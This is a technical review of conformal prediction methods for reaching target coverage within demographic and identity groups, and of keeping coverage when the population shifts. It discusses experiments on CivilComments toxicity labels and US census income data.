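The errors are concentrated in the groups of toxic comments, and accuracy in the worst group is only 56.0%. When each prediction set contains a single label, a group's coverage equals its accuracy, so one group's coverage can be 34 points below the target while average coverage is above it.

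A higher target forces the method to mark some comments as uncertain by giving them both labels. Going from 92.2% to 95% means covering another 2.8% of comments. If the second label is right at most half the time, at least 5.6% of comments must receive both labels, or about 14% for a 99% target. A higher target tests the uncertainty estimates much better than one the method can meet without extra labels, because it shows whether those labels go to the toxic comments that the classifier misses.

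The smallest usable calibration set grows from nine cases at a 90% coverage target to 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%. By Marques's calculation, staying within one percentage point of the target takes fewer cases at 95% (1,270) than at 90% (2,429), but one point is a fifth of the permitted misses at 95% and a tenth at 90%. Reporting results at several targets shows whether a method's advantage depends on the target chosen.

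On the yes-or-no version of ACSIncome, by contrast, even a 90% target requires many sets with both labels.

Braun and colleagues object to groups defined by the answer, and their objection applies to the toxic groups. Suppose raters find 8% of comments with a certain kind of wording toxic, and nothing in the text distinguishes these from the rest. The set {non-toxic} then has 92% coverage for all such comments, as it should, but 0% coverage for the toxic ones. Low coverage in a toxic group means that the sets miss abuse, which matters to a moderator, but it does not prove that the sets misstate the uncertainty given the text.

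### Twelve groups in a Pew survey

*Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (Rafe and Das, 2026) shows how these problems combine in a study with small groups. The study used answers from 4,591 US adults in a 2024 Pew Research Center survey. Its models predicted what effect each person expected AI to have, on a five-step scale from very positive to very negative. Crossing four categories of race and ethnicity with three levels of education gave twelve groups. The researchers divided the data 100 times into training, calibration and test sets, with 32 to 355 calibration cases per group.

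They compared a common threshold, separate thresholds and a regularised version, which moves each group's threshold towards the common one:

regularised threshold = w × group threshold + (1 − w) × common threshold, with w = n ÷ (n + 50).

The weight w was 0.39 for the smallest group and 0.88 for the largest. The method is a compromise between bias and noise, and it has no coverage guarantee. The table shows the results for the paper's most accurate model, a set of gradient-boosted trees, with survey weights and a 90% target. The range of group averages comes from the paper's coverage figures for each group.

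| Threshold | Overall coverage | Average best–worst gap within a split | Range of group averages over 100 splits | Average labels per set |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Common | 90.5% | 13.5 points | 86.7%–92.3% | 3.240 |
| Separate | 90.8% | 14.7 points | 89.7%–93.5% | 3.275 |
| Regularised | 90.6% | 13.3 points | 89.5%–92.9% | 3.251 |

Rafe and Das conclude that separate thresholds made the results worse, because both the gap and the sets grew. Their 95% interval for the increase in the gap is 0.4 to 2.1 points. With regularised thresholds, the change in the gap was indistinguishable from zero.

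Separate thresholds brought the groups closer to the target on average. The group averages span 3.8 points instead of 5.6, and the lowest rises from 86.7% to 89.7%. However, individual calibrations became more erratic. This instability matters to anyone who calibrates only once, but it does not mean that the groups' true coverages moved apart.

Most of the 13.5-point gap between the best- and worst-covered groups may be due to chance. The test groups were about as small as the calibration groups. A rough calculation that treats the groups as independent gives an average gap of about 12 points for groups of these sizes, even if coverage were exactly on target in every group. The measured gap was 11.5 points without survey weights. Weighting raised it by 2.0 points, which Rafe and Das attribute to the greater weight of underrepresented groups. Unequal weights also make the estimates noisier,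 which by itself widens the gap.

Even the lowest group average, 86.7% for Black college graduates, is uncertain, because the whole survey has only 151 people in that group. Before weighting, that implies a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the average is only 1.4 standard errors below the target. Coarser groups give smaller gaps, as expected: 5.0 points for the four racial categories and 2.7 for the three levels of education. Merging groups can hide real differences as well as remove noise, and these figures don't show how much of the reduction comes from each.

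### Testing coverage without fixed groups

Braun and colleagues propose a test that can find poorly covered cases without a list of groups. They train a second classifier to predict, from a case's inputs, whether the case's prediction set contains the true answer. If coverage is 90% for every input, no classifier can do better than always predicting 90%. If one does better, coverage must be higher for some kinds of cases than for others.

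Their recommended measure, L₁-ERT, estimates the average distance between the coverage at each input and the target. Where the second classifier predicts coverage above 90%, a covered case scores +0.1 and a missed case −0.9. Where it predicts coverage below 90%, the signs reverse. L₁-ERT is the average score over all cases. For example, if the classifier predicts coverage below 90% for a quarter of the cases and above 90% for the rest, and the actual coverage is 80% and 93.3%, the result is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 3.3, or about 5 percentage points. Each case needs a prediction from a classifier that did not train on it, because otherwise the classifier could find patterns in pure noise.

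The researchers compared measures on simulated data with eight inputs, only one of which affected how much the answers varied. They built one collection of prediction sets with the standard method and another with exact 90% coverage at every input, and tested both on 1,500 cases.

| Measure | Standard method | Exact coverage at every input |
|---|---:|---:|
| L₁-ERT | 9.1 points | −0.5 points |
| Average coverage deviation over automatically formed clusters | 1.6 points | 1.4 points |
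| Lowest coverage in any slice of the inputs | 74.0% | 79.0% |

The true average deviation was 9.8 points for the standard method and zero for the exact sets. The clusters mixed easy and hard cases, so their average deviation barely changed. The search for the worst slice reported a failure even where none existed, because it picked whichever of many slices looked worst by chance, and this still happened with 50,000 test cases.

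L₁-ERT is on average a lower bound, so a low value can mean either good coverage or a weak second classifier. It also averages over the population, so a group that makes up 1% of cases and whose coverage falls ten points short adds only 0.1 points. To judge coverage for a particular small group, a researcher still has to name the group and collect enough cases from it.

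## Which methods restore coverage within groups, and at what price?

A single threshold gives a group low coverage when its members tend to have higher nonconformity scores than other people. The usual remedy is a threshold that varies by group. The simplest method calibrates each group separately, and more elaborate ones handle groups that overlap, depend on the outcome being predicted or are unknown at prediction time. In tests on both datasets, the best of these methods brought group coverage closer to a 90% target than a single threshold did. But they need more calibration data and records of group membership, and they often produce larger prediction sets.

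### A separate threshold for each group

Mondrian conformal prediction runs split conformal prediction separately for each group. The groups must not overlap, like the rectangles in the Piet Mondrian paintings that give the method its name. If all cases are exchangeable, so are the cases within each group. The coverage theorem therefore holds in every group, where n is now the number of calibration cases in that group.

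The groups may depend on the label. For example, class-wise methods set one threshold for toxic comments and another for non-toxic comments, and each candidate label has to pass its own threshold. *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (Aldirawi and Guo, 2026) also allows a different target for each group, so a moderator could ask for 95% coverage on toxic comments and 90% on the rest.

Very small groups get prediction sets that contain every answer. Aldirawi and Guo show that this happens with the standard formula and with every other deterministic method that uses only the group's own calibration cases and guarantees coverage for all exchangeable data. Suppose a group has four calibration cases and a fifth member arrives. In one possible population, exactly one of the five has an enormous score, and it is equally likely to be any of them. With probability 1/5 it is the new member, and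 the four calibration scores all look ordinary. A method that sets a finite threshold from such scores will miss the new member's true answer, so its error rate is at least 20%, twice what a 90% target allows. To give smaller sets with the same guarantee, a method has to use information from other groups.

In small groups, coverage also changes in steps. With 18 calibration cases, the threshold is the largest score, and average coverage is 18/19, or 94.7%. With 19 cases, the threshold is the second-largest score, and average coverage is 18/20, or exactly 90%.

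### The largest threshold among a person's groups

Everyone in ACSIncome has both a race and a sex, so groups defined by race overlap with groups defined by sex. Mondrian prediction would need a separate group for every combination, and some of these groups would be tiny. Barber and colleagues instead calibrate one threshold per group and give each person the largest threshold among the groups they belong to.

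Suppose the nonconformity score is the error in predicted income, and separate calibration for 90% coverage gives thresholds of $35,000 for men, $25,000 for women, $32,000 for White people and $28,000 for Black people. If each person gets the larger of their two thresholds, a Black woman gets $28,000 and a White woman $32,000. Both are more than the $25,000 women need, so coverage for women is above 90%. Men all get $35,000, which keeps their coverage at exactly 90% but raises coverage above 90% for Black people and White people.

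A larger threshold never removes an answer from a prediction set, so every group has at least the target coverage. But the sets are larger than necessary, and more calibration data generally won't fix this. Aldirawi and Guo call the excess that remains with unlimited data the reconciliation gap. They also study calibrating the final, combined set directly. In experiments on simulated data and eye-disease scores, this sometimes made the sets smaller, but neither approach was always better.

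The excess is large when people belong to many groups. Jung and colleagues' *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction* includes a simulation in which ten yes-or-no features define twenty groups, so every case belongs to ten of them. Some features add much more noise to the answer than others. The largest-threshold method uses a noisy group's threshold for most cases, because most belong to at least one such group, so it covered significantly more than 90% of answers in nearly all groups.

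### One regression for all groups

Jung and colleagues propose BatchGCP, which fits all the thresholds together. A person's threshold is a starting value plus an adjustment for each group they belong to:

t(x) = t₀ + the sum of λ_g over all groups g that contain x.

A Black woman's threshold, for instance, is t₀ + λ(Black) + λ(female). BatchGCP chooses the adjustments that minimise the average pinball loss on the calibration set. This is the unequal penalty that quantile regression uses. For a 90% target, a case with score s and threshold t has a loss of

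- 0.9 × (s − t) if s is above t, so that the prediction set misses the true answer
- 0.1 × (t − s) otherwise.

To see why this gives every group 90% coverage, suppose a group has 1,000 calibration cases and the current thresholds cover 850 of them. Raising the group's adjustment by a small amount ε increases the loss of each covered case by 0.1ε and reduces the loss of each missed case by 0.9ε. This adds 85ε and removes 135ε, so the total loss falls by 50ε. If the thresholds covered 950 cases, lowering the adjustment would reduce the loss instead. With 900 covered cases, the two effects are both 90ε and cancel.

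In general, the total loss changes by ε × (number of cases in the group) × (coverage − 0.9). At the minimum, no small change to any adjustment can reduce the loss, so coverage must be 0.9 in every group. This holds even when groups overlap, because each group has its own adjustment and therefore its own condition. The problem is also convex, so a solver cannot get stuck in a false minimum. Jung and colleagues report calibration times of a few seconds for tens of thousands of cases.

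With a finite calibration set, the balance is slightly off because some scores lie exactly on the threshold. Bairaktari and colleagues prove that, without ties, the number of these scores is at most the number of adjustments. With seven groups, each group's number of misses on the calibration set is therefore within seven of the ideal. On new cases, there is also the usual sampling error.

As with overlapping identities in CivilComments, the guarantee covers only the listed groups, so coverage could still be low for Black women unless they are listed as a group too. Adding a group that contains everyone also guarantees marginal coverage.

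Within a group, the thresholds may still adapt poorly to individuals. If t₀ is the same for everyone and the score is the distance between true and predicted income, BatchGCP can produce at most twelve interval widths, one for each combination of two sexes and six race categories (five listed races and a remainder). A teacher and a stockbroker of the same race and sex would get equally wide intervals.

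### Coverage at every threshold

A method can also reach 90% coverage in a group by covering 80% of the members who have low thresholds and all of those who have high ones. BatchMVP, from the same paper, is designed to reach 90% coverage among the members of each group who share a threshold.

The procedure first rounds all thresholds to a grid, then finds the combination of group and threshold with the largest coverage error, weighted by how common that combination is. It shifts the threshold for those cases to the grid value that best corrects their coverage, and repeats the search until the remaining errors are small. Every shift reduces the pinball loss, so the procedure must end. Because of the weighting, rare combinations may keep larger errors.

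### Experiment: race and sex in California

Jung and colleagues tested both methods on 2018 census data, with a 90% target. They used 60% of California's records for training an income model, 20% for calibration and 20% for testing, and averaged the results over 50 random splits. The seven groups were the two sexes and the five largest race codes. The score was the error in predicted income.

They compared four methods:

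| Method | Group coverage in California |
|---|---|
| Common threshold | Too low in some groups and too high in others |
| Largest threshold | Well above 90% in some groups, with generally much larger prediction sets |
| BatchGCP | Nearly perfect in all seven groups |
| BatchMVP | Nearly perfect, but slightly less accurate than BatchGCP |

BatchMVP is meant to give correct coverage at each threshold, and it did this better than BatchGCP. It needed an average of 10.6 rounds of corrections in California, and between 9.7 and 13.2 in the nine other large states where Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment.

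This is a favourable test for the new methods because the groups are known at prediction time and California has a lot of data. A fifth of the state's records would include about 1,700 Black people, based on Ghodsi and colleagues' counts for 2019. When a group of that size is calibrated separately, its coverage has a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. Averaging over 50 splits largely hides this variation.

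The experiment also omits an obvious baseline, a separate threshold for each combination of race and sex. California has enough data to try this for at least the larger combinations. Without that comparison, the results show that BatchGCP is better than using the largest threshold, but not that overlapping groups in California require a regression.

### Kandinsky conformal prediction

BatchGCP can make a prediction for a new case only if the case's groups are already known. It therefore can't be used with the sixteen groups in CivilComments, which depend on the toxicity label, or with the states in ACSIncome when the data omit them. Bairaktari and colleagues extend the regression to both situations with a method they named after Wassily Kandinsky's paintings of overlapping circles.

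1. For every group G, find a function Φ_G(x, y) that gives the probability that a case with input x and answer y belongs to G. If membership is known, this is simply 1 or 0.
2. On the calibration set, choose the numbers β_G that minimise the average pinball loss of the threshold q(x, y) = Σ β_G Φ_G(x, y), where the sum runs over all groups.
3. For a new input x, compute q(x, y) for each candidate answer y. Admit y to the prediction set if its score is at most q(x, y).

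The scores must not tie, so the method can add a small random term to each one. The randomised form of adaptive prediction sets already includes such a term.

Suppose a classifier gives a new comment a 30% probability of being toxic. Among toxic comments given about the same probability, 15% mention Muslims and 20% mention women. The threshold for the candidate label "toxic" then includes 0.15 times the β for toxic comments that mention Muslims and 0.20 times the β for those that mention women. The threshold for "non-toxic" uses the corresponding shares among non-toxic comments.

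This works without knowing what the comment mentions because the score depends only on the classifier's output and the label (and the random element). Among cases with the same output and label, those inside and outside group G therefore have the same coverage. At the minimum of the pinball loss, coverage is 90% when each case is weighted by its probability of belonging to G, and this weighted average equals coverage within the group. The method corrects the average for comments about Muslims, but it treats a comment about Muslims and one about Christians identically if they have the same predicted probability.

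The proof assumes that the probabilities Φ_G are correct. In practice, Bairaktari and colleagues estimate them with gradient-boosted trees, and the theorem doesn't account for errors in these estimates.

Anyone applying the method to known groups should also check that every case belongs to at least one group. In CivilComments, a comment that mentions none of the eight identities would have Φ_G = 0 for all sixteen groups, so its threshold would be zero and its prediction set would almost always be empty. Adding either a group for all comments or the two groups suggested earlier for comments without an identity solves this.

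The earlier methods are special cases of this regression. If groups depend only on the inputs and membership is known, the regression is essentially BatchGCP. If the groups also don't overlap, each β_G is the 90% quantile of the scores in its group, as in Mondrian prediction but without the small n + 1 correction.

### Why rare groups fare worst

Let π be a group's share of the population, K the number of groups and n the number of calibration cases. Bairaktari and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, every group satisfies

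|group coverage − (1 − α)| ≤ (1/π) × [C√(K/n) + K/n + max(α, 1 − α) × √(2 ln(4/δ)/n)].

C is a constant whose value the theorem does not specify. The factor 1/π appears because the regression controls each group's contribution to the population's average error, and that contribution is π times the group's own coverage error. If the contribution is at most 0.1 points, coverage can be off by 0.2 points in a group that makes up half of the population and by 10 points in a group that makes up 1%.

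For small groups, the bound is too loose to be useful. If half of the pooled CivilComments data (89,481 comments) is used for calibration and δ is 5%, the last term in the brackets is 0.9 points. Dividing by π gives 8.4 points for non-toxic comments that mention women, which make up 10.6% of the test set, and 229 points for toxic comments that mention other religions, which make up 0.4%. Reducing this term alone to five points for the smallest group would take about 190 million calibration comments.

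Real errors are probably much smaller than the theorem's bound. When groups don't overlap, the error depends on the number of calibration cases in the group itself. About 350 comments from the smallest group would give a standard deviation of 1.6 points. By this calculation, a group that is 27 times smaller has errors about five times as large, while the bound is 27 times as large.

Including the new case in the regression gives a tighter bound on average coverage. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) developed this approach for groups defined by the inputs, and Bairaktari and colleagues extended it to groups that depend on the answer. For known groups, the average coverage error is at most K/((n + 1)π), or 4.6 points for the smallest group in the example. This average is over calibration sets, so the error from a single calibration can be larger.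 The method also takes far more computing time because it runs a new regression for every candidate label of every new comment.

The single regression nevertheless now has a much better theoretical guarantee. In the original analysis of BatchGCP, the error bound shrinks with the fourth root of the number of calibration cases per group, so halving the bound takes sixteen times as much data. In Bairaktari and colleagues' analysis, the bound shrinks with the square root, so halving it takes four times as much. Duchi's *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* also studies quantile regression on held-out data as a way to get approximate group coverage.

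### Experiment: 31 states with the state hidden

Bairaktari and colleagues first tested their method on income ranges in ACSIncome, with a 90% coverage target. They used the design described earlier, with 4,000 calibration records and 2,000 test records from each of 31 states.

The researchers tested two versions of Kandinsky prediction. One estimated the probability of each state from a person's features and income, and the other from the model's predicted quantiles and the person's income. They compared both with a common threshold and with the highest threshold of any group. They also varied the number of states while keeping the number of records per state constant.

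Both Kandinsky versions had a lower average coverage deviation than the alternatives, and their deviation stayed stable as the number of states grew. They also had the smallest gap between the best- and worst-covered states. The version based on predicted quantiles was slightly more accurate, which the researchers attribute to it having fewer inputs to learn from.

That version was accurate, but its prediction sets grew as more states were added. The version based on personal features produced sets of moderate, stable size. One possible explanation for the growth is that two predicted quantiles and an income give little information about where someone lives. The estimated probabilities for different states would then be very similar, and the regression might need large, opposing values of β to separate them. The threshold could then change sharply with the candidate income. Because the threshold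 depends on the candidate income, a prediction set need not be a single unbroken range.

The paper shows its results in plots, and small differences between them may be due to chance. With 2,000 test records per state, chance alone produces an average deviation of about half a percentage point, even if coverage is exactly right in every state. The amount of training data is unclear. If the appendix's total of 31,000 records is correct, the model and the estimates of state membership used only a tenth of the data stated in the main text.

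This experiment tests hidden groups but not rare ones, because every state has the same number of records. Even so, the theoretical bound weakens as states are added. With δ at 5%, its last term, divided by π, rises from 6 points with two states to 23 points with 31.

### Experiment: sixteen groups of comments

The CivilComments experiment is harder because the groups overlap, depend on the label and differ greatly in size. Bairaktari and colleagues used the calibration comments to estimate group membership from a DistilBERT classifier's output and the toxicity label. They again targeted 90% coverage, and they reshuffled the data 100 times.

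The best method depended on the amount of calibration data. The table shows the average number of calibration comments per group. Estimates for the smallest group are based on its share of the pooled data.

| Average per group | Smallest group (estimate) | Lowest average coverage deviation |
|---:|---:|---|
| 250 | 29 | Class-wise thresholds |
| More than 500 | More than 58 | Kandinsky |

Class-wise thresholds do well with little data because each threshold is set using all the comments with one label. At an average of 250 comments per group, the calibration set has about 840 toxic comments, which is enough to set one threshold but not eight. Class-wise thresholds also don't require identity labels.

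More data did not improve the class-wise results, because one threshold per class cannot correct differences between identities. Koh and colleagues' classifier with balanced labels was far less accurate on non-toxic comments that mention Black people than on those that mention Christians. If the scores differ in a similar way, a common threshold for non-toxic comments covers too few of those that mention Black people and too many of those that mention Christians, even when the threshold is estimated precisely.

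With an average of 4,000 calibration comments per group, Kandinsky prediction came closest to the target coverage for most of the sixteen groups, with moderate set sizes. Bairaktari and colleagues report the best-calibrated coverage for groups with more than 2,000 calibration comments. Judging by the proportions in the official test set, all eight non-toxic groups would be that large, but only about two of the eight toxic groups would be, those that mention women or White people. The smallest toxic group would have about 460 comments. The method therefore worked best mostly in groups where the classifier already makes fewer mistakes.

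The choice of method depends on the size of the smallest group that matters. Class-wise thresholds are a sensible default when an identity has only a few dozen labelled comments, and Kandinsky prediction is likely to be better when it has thousands. For group sizes in between, the average deviation over sixteen groups is a poor guide to the deviation in any one group.

### The price in set size

Some of the increase in set size is unavoidable, because members of a group with low coverage need more labels or wider ranges. On CivilComments, for example, the DistilBERT baseline correctly classified 57.4% of toxic comments that mention other religions. If its accuracy were the same on all toxic comments, reaching 90% coverage would mean adding the label "toxic" for about a third of them, or roughly 3.7% of all comments.

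The classifier gives each of these comments a higher probability of being non-toxic than toxic. If its probabilities are accurate, at least as many non-toxic comments receive similar probabilities and would also gain the toxic label. Catching the missed abuse would therefore give at least 7% of all comments both labels or a wrong label.

Exact group coverage also lowers coverage in groups that are above the target. Under the same assumptions, the baseline's prediction sets contain the correct label for about 97% of non-toxic comments. Lowering this to 90% removes the correct label from the sets of about 7% of those comments. A user who only wants coverage of at least 90% can use the larger of the common and group-specific thresholds for each group, which produces larger sets.

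Liu and colleagues, in *Beyond Procedure*, give figures for the price on ACSIncome. Their model predicts an income bracket, and the target is 90%.

| Group | Coverage, common threshold | Brackets per set | Coverage, Mondrian | Brackets per set |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| White | 90.5% | 5.37 | 89.3% | 6.95 |
| Black | 88.8% | 5.34 | 90.1% | 7.67 |
| Asian | 87.3% | 5.19 | 87.2% | 6.90 |
| Two or more races | 89.4% | 5.33 | 91.1% | 7.64 |
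| All other races | 87.8% | 5.44 | 90.6% | 7.98 |

Mondrian prediction reduced the average deviation from 1.4 to 1.0 points, while the average set grew by about two brackets. The gap between the best- and worst-covered groups did not shrink, because coverage for Asian people stayed at 87%.

Separate thresholds for each race cannot explain this increase by themselves. Coverage fell for White people, which suggests that their threshold was lower. With the same scores, a lower threshold can only remove brackets from their prediction sets, yet those sets grew by 1.6 brackets on average. The two methods must differ in some other way, such as thresholds that might also depend on the income bracket. The table is therefore weak evidence that calibrating by race makes prediction sets larger.

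A compromise that pools the groups into two clusters produced much smaller prediction sets. It raised coverage for Asian people to 89.3% with 5.74 brackets per set, but left coverage for all other races at 87.6%.

Aldirawi and Guo combine regression with separate calibration to limit the excess from overlapping groups. They first fit adjustments on independent data, for example one per group as in BatchGCP, and subtract them from the scores. Then they calibrate each group on the corrected scores and combine the sets. The separate calibrations preserve an exact guarantee of at least the target coverage in each group. If the adjustments have made the groups similar, their thresholds are nearly equal and combining the sets adds little.

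### The price in data and group labels

The methods also differ in the group information they require.

| Method | Groups it can handle | Needs group labels in advance | Needs the group of a new case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-wise thresholds | The answer labels themselves | No | No |
| Mondrian | Groups that do not overlap | Yes | Yes, except for parts defined by the answer |
| Largest threshold | Overlapping groups | Yes | No, but sets are larger if the group is hidden |
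| BatchGCP and BatchMVP | Overlapping groups defined by the inputs | Yes | Yes |
| Kandinsky | Overlapping, label-dependent or hidden groups | Yes, to estimate membership | No |

Kandinsky prediction doesn't require asking new people for their race or state, but it still requires this information for an earlier sample. That sample can be the training data, as in the ACSIncome experiment, or the calibration data, as in the CivilComments experiment.

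When a group has few labelled cases, data from similar groups can help. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* tests this on incomes in small areas of California. Adding 20 records from an area to the data from the other areas narrowed the average predicted income range by 67%, from about $531,000 to $174,906. The method also compared favourably with ordinary conformal prediction using only the area's own records, split evenly between training and calibration. With 20 records, that split leaves ten for calibration, one more than the minimum for a 90% target.

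Other studies deal with scarce data by merging or excluding groups. *FedCF* (2025) divides incomes in ACSIncome into four brackets and groups people by race. It keeps all nine race codes when the data cover every state and territory, but merges them into six for the continental United States. *Tilted Mondrian* (2026) compares men and women within levels of education, using census records from 2014 to 2018 to predict occupation. It tests only levels with at least 200 test cases of each sex. With 200 cases, a group's measured coverage still has a standard error of about two percentage points.

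All the methods in the table require someone to decide which groups matter. *Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups* (2026) presents a method intended to learn the groups from the data instead. This could reveal a poorly covered group that nobody thought to list, but a user who needs to know whether a particular minority group is well covered still has to specify that group and measure its coverage.

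## Does coverage survive when the population really changes?

Coverage can rise as well as fall when a population changes. *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* calibrated income ranges in California and used them in Pennsylvania, where coverage was clearly above the 90% target. In other studies, coverage fell to 60% or even 12%. Weighting the calibration data can restore average coverage if only the group proportions have changed. If the cases within a group have changed too, a method generally needs labelled examples from the new population.

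### From California to Pennsylvania

The test used about 78,000 census records from California and 14,000 from Pennsylvania, all from 2018. The researchers trained a quantile regression model on half of the California records and calibrated it on the other half, using the score from conformalized quantile regression. They then measured coverage on the Pennsylvania records, and repeated the test 50 times.

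The paper plots the standard method's excess coverage but doesn't give a number. In samples of this size, chance rarely moves coverage by more than about 0.6 points. The excess may occur because incomes vary less among similar people in Pennsylvania, which would make ranges that suit Californians too wide there. The researchers describe the move as a covariate shift, but they did not check whether people with the same record earn the same in both states.

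The result is for the whole population, so it doesn't rule out low coverage in a group.

### Correcting the threshold after every case

The same paper tests MultiValid Prediction (MVP), an online method that predicts one person's income, receives the true figure, and adjusts before the next prediction. MVP started from the Californian calibration data. Its coverage in Pennsylvania was very close to 90%, and its ranges were narrower than the standard ones.

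MVP rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1 and divides the possible thresholds into 40 bins. For each combination of group and bin, it keeps a running balance:

V = cases covered − 0.9 × all cases.

For example, after 100 cases with 85 covered, the balance V is −5. When a new person arrives, MVP converts each balance into a number that has the same sign but grows steeply with the size of the error. In each bin, it adds up these numbers for all the groups the person belongs to.

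Suppose the total is −3 in one bin and +1 in the next. MVP chooses a threshold just inside the first bin with probability 1/4 and one just inside the second with probability 3/4, so the expected total is 1/4 × (−3) + 3/4 × 1 = 0. The two thresholds are almost equal, so the person's true income is almost equally likely to be in the range whichever one MVP uses. On average, the new case therefore adds almost nothing to the accumulated errors. If too few cases have been covered in every bin, MVP uses the highest threshold, and if too many have been covered in every bin, it uses the lowest.

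The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses each new case after seeing all the earlier ones. For every group and bin, the coverage error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of cases, as long as the scores are not concentrated at single values.

But MVP needs the true answer after every prediction. In moderation, that would mean a human verdict on every comment, which would make the classifier largely redundant. The comparison in Pennsylvania is also uneven, because MVP received Pennsylvanian incomes while the standard method relied on Californian ones. It would be fairer to compare MVP with a method that also recalibrated on the incoming data. The paper does not report coverage by group in Pennsylvania for either method.

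An online method that tracks only overall coverage can still fall short of its target in some groups. The researchers compared MVP with such a method, adaptive conformal inference, on 20 years of prices for one stock. They defined 20 overlapping groups of trading days and added a different amount of noise to each. Adaptive conformal inference's coverage was very close to the 90% target overall but well below it in most groups, while MVP's was close to the target in all of them.

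### Weighting the calibration data

Without new labels, a researcher can still weight each calibration case by how much more common its inputs are in the new population. Tibshirani and others introduced this method, weighted conformal prediction, in 2019. Let w(Xᵢ) be the weight of the calibration case with input Xᵢ. As Bhattacharyya and Barber present the method, the threshold for a new case with input X is the smallest q for which

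(total weight of calibration cases with scores up to q) ÷ (w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

The new case's weight, w(X), appears only in the denominator, as if its score were infinite. If all weights are equal, the rule becomes the standard one, with its n + 1 correction. If w(X) is more than a share α of the total weight, no finite threshold satisfies the condition, so the prediction set contains every answer. With 1,000 calibration cases of average weight 1 and a 90% target (α = 0.1), this happens when w(X) is above 111, which means the calibration data contain almost nobody like the new person.

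The group-weighted method described earlier weights each case by its group's new share of the population divided by its old share. It leaves the new case's weight out of the total used to normalize the weights, so everyone gets the same threshold.

The earlier population had 900 people in group A and 100 in group B. If B grows to half the population, each calibration score from B counts nine times as much as one from A. The table shows invented coverages for three thresholds.

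| Threshold | Coverage in A | Coverage in B | Average, old shares | Average, new shares |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.80 | 93.3% | 60% | 90.0% | 76.7% |
| 0.90 | 97% | 75% | 94.8% | 86.0% |
| 0.95 | 98% | 82% | 96.4% | 90.0% |

The standard method would give 0.80, and the weighted method gives 0.95. The higher value restores average coverage without any new labels, but coverage in B is still only 82%.

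Weighting also makes the threshold less stable because it reduces the effective sample size. A common measure of that size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 1,800² ÷ 9,000 = 360, so the 1,000 weighted calibration cases are equivalent to only 360 equally weighted ones.

Group weighting is most useful when there are many groups that are too small for their own thresholds. Bhattacharyya and Barber note that a separate guarantee for each group is meaningful only if the groups are fairly large, and that their guarantee allows small groups if there are many. Group weighting treats a group with no calibration cases as having infinite scores, so if such a group makes up more than a tenth of the new population, a 90% target gives everyone an unlimited prediction set.

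### Limiting extreme weights

Estimating a weight for every possible record is much harder than estimating a few group shares, and a handful of calibration cases with huge weights can determine the threshold. In *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, Wang and Goel (2026) cap the weights and correct for the error the cap introduces.

1. Choose a cap and estimate the weights from unlabelled cases in both populations, allowing none above the cap. With groups, the estimate is the ratio of new to old share or the cap, whichever is smaller.
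2. Calculate the average weight in the old population. Exact weights average 1, so the amount by which the capped average falls short of 1 measures the error.
3. Raise the target coverage by this amount, plus a margin for estimation error.

In the example with groups A and B, the exact weights are 0.56 and 5. A cap of 4.5 lowers the average weight to 0.95. The missing weight represents 5% of the new population, so the user asks for 95% coverage instead of 90%, which is enough even if the prediction sets miss all of those people.

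Wang and Goel tested this on Communities and Crime, a dataset of 1,994 US communities. They trained a small neural network on half of the communities to predict the violent crime rate. They then split the rest at the median population share of one racial group, calibrated on the communities below the median, and tested on those above it. They did this for four groups, with a target of 80% coverage and 30 trials.

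For the Hispanic and Asian populations, capped weights gave average coverage close to 80% with little variation, while coverage with uncapped weights varied widely. For the White population, coverage was slightly too high with all methods. For the Black population, coverage was far too low with the standard method, a rival weighting method and tightly capped weights, and only uncapped weights and weights with high caps avoided this problem.

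Wang and Goel suggest that their family of weight functions may not have captured the change for the Black population. The design also makes weighting difficult, because every test community has a higher share of the chosen group than any calibration community, which leaves no ratio of frequencies to estimate for the full record. Weighting can work only through the neural network's internal features, where the calibration and test communities may overlap. The test also measures coverage of communities' crime rates, so it does not show how well a method works for Black individuals.

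The best cap varied between datasets. When Wang and Goel classified animals in photographs from new camera locations, low caps kept average coverage near 80%, but caps of 40 and 80 left it significantly too low. They list coverage within groups under covariate shift as a next step. For groups defined by the inputs, one could apply the weights separately inside each group, but both the division into groups and the weighting would reduce the effective number of calibration cases.

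### When the new proportions are unknown

Wang and colleagues estimate the new group shares with a classifier that predicts each case's group. One version uses the predicted probabilities for the individual case, and another averages them over the whole test population. With λₖ for the estimated share of group k, nₖ for its number of calibration cases and mₖ(q) for how many of them have scores up to q, the threshold is the smallest q for which

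λ₁m₁(q)/(n₁ + 1) + … + λₖmₖ(q)/(nₖ + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

They tested both versions on photographs from 26 categories with three classes each. They created 100 test populations with randomly drawn proportions, often dominated by a few categories, and set a coverage target of 95%. The standard method fell short in some populations, while both versions reached the target in all of them. Using the hardest category's threshold also reached the target in every population, but coverage was far higher than needed.

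Such categories are easy to recognise in a photograph, but the estimate is less reliable when a group is hard to identify from the inputs. Suppose an input signal is present for 80% of group B and 20% of group A, and B makes up 10% of the old population. A classifier with accurate probabilities for that population gives people with the signal a 31% chance of belonging to B, and everyone else a 3% chance. If B grows to half of the population, the classifier's probabilities of belonging to B average only 17%.

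A researcher can correct this estimate if the distribution within each group hasn't changed. The signal is now present in 50% of people, so solving 0.8λ + 0.2(1 − λ) = 0.5 gives the correct share, λ = 0.5. Some correction of this kind would be essential for ACSIncome, because a person's age and occupation aren't enough to identify their state.

In *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction*, Yang and Jin (2026) build a prediction set for each group and return the union, so they don't need to estimate the proportions. If one group's income range is $30,000–$60,000 and another's is $50,000–$90,000, the union is $30,000–$90,000. As with the largest-threshold method, coverage is at least 90% in every group and therefore in every mixture of them.

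The union can be much larger than necessary, so Yang and Jin also learn a score that makes the groups' sets overlap more. The score adds the groups' estimated probabilities for an answer, giving more weight to the groups that are hardest to cover for that input. In simulations, label sets were 34% smaller than with a plain union, and ranges for numeric outcomes like income were about 22% narrower.

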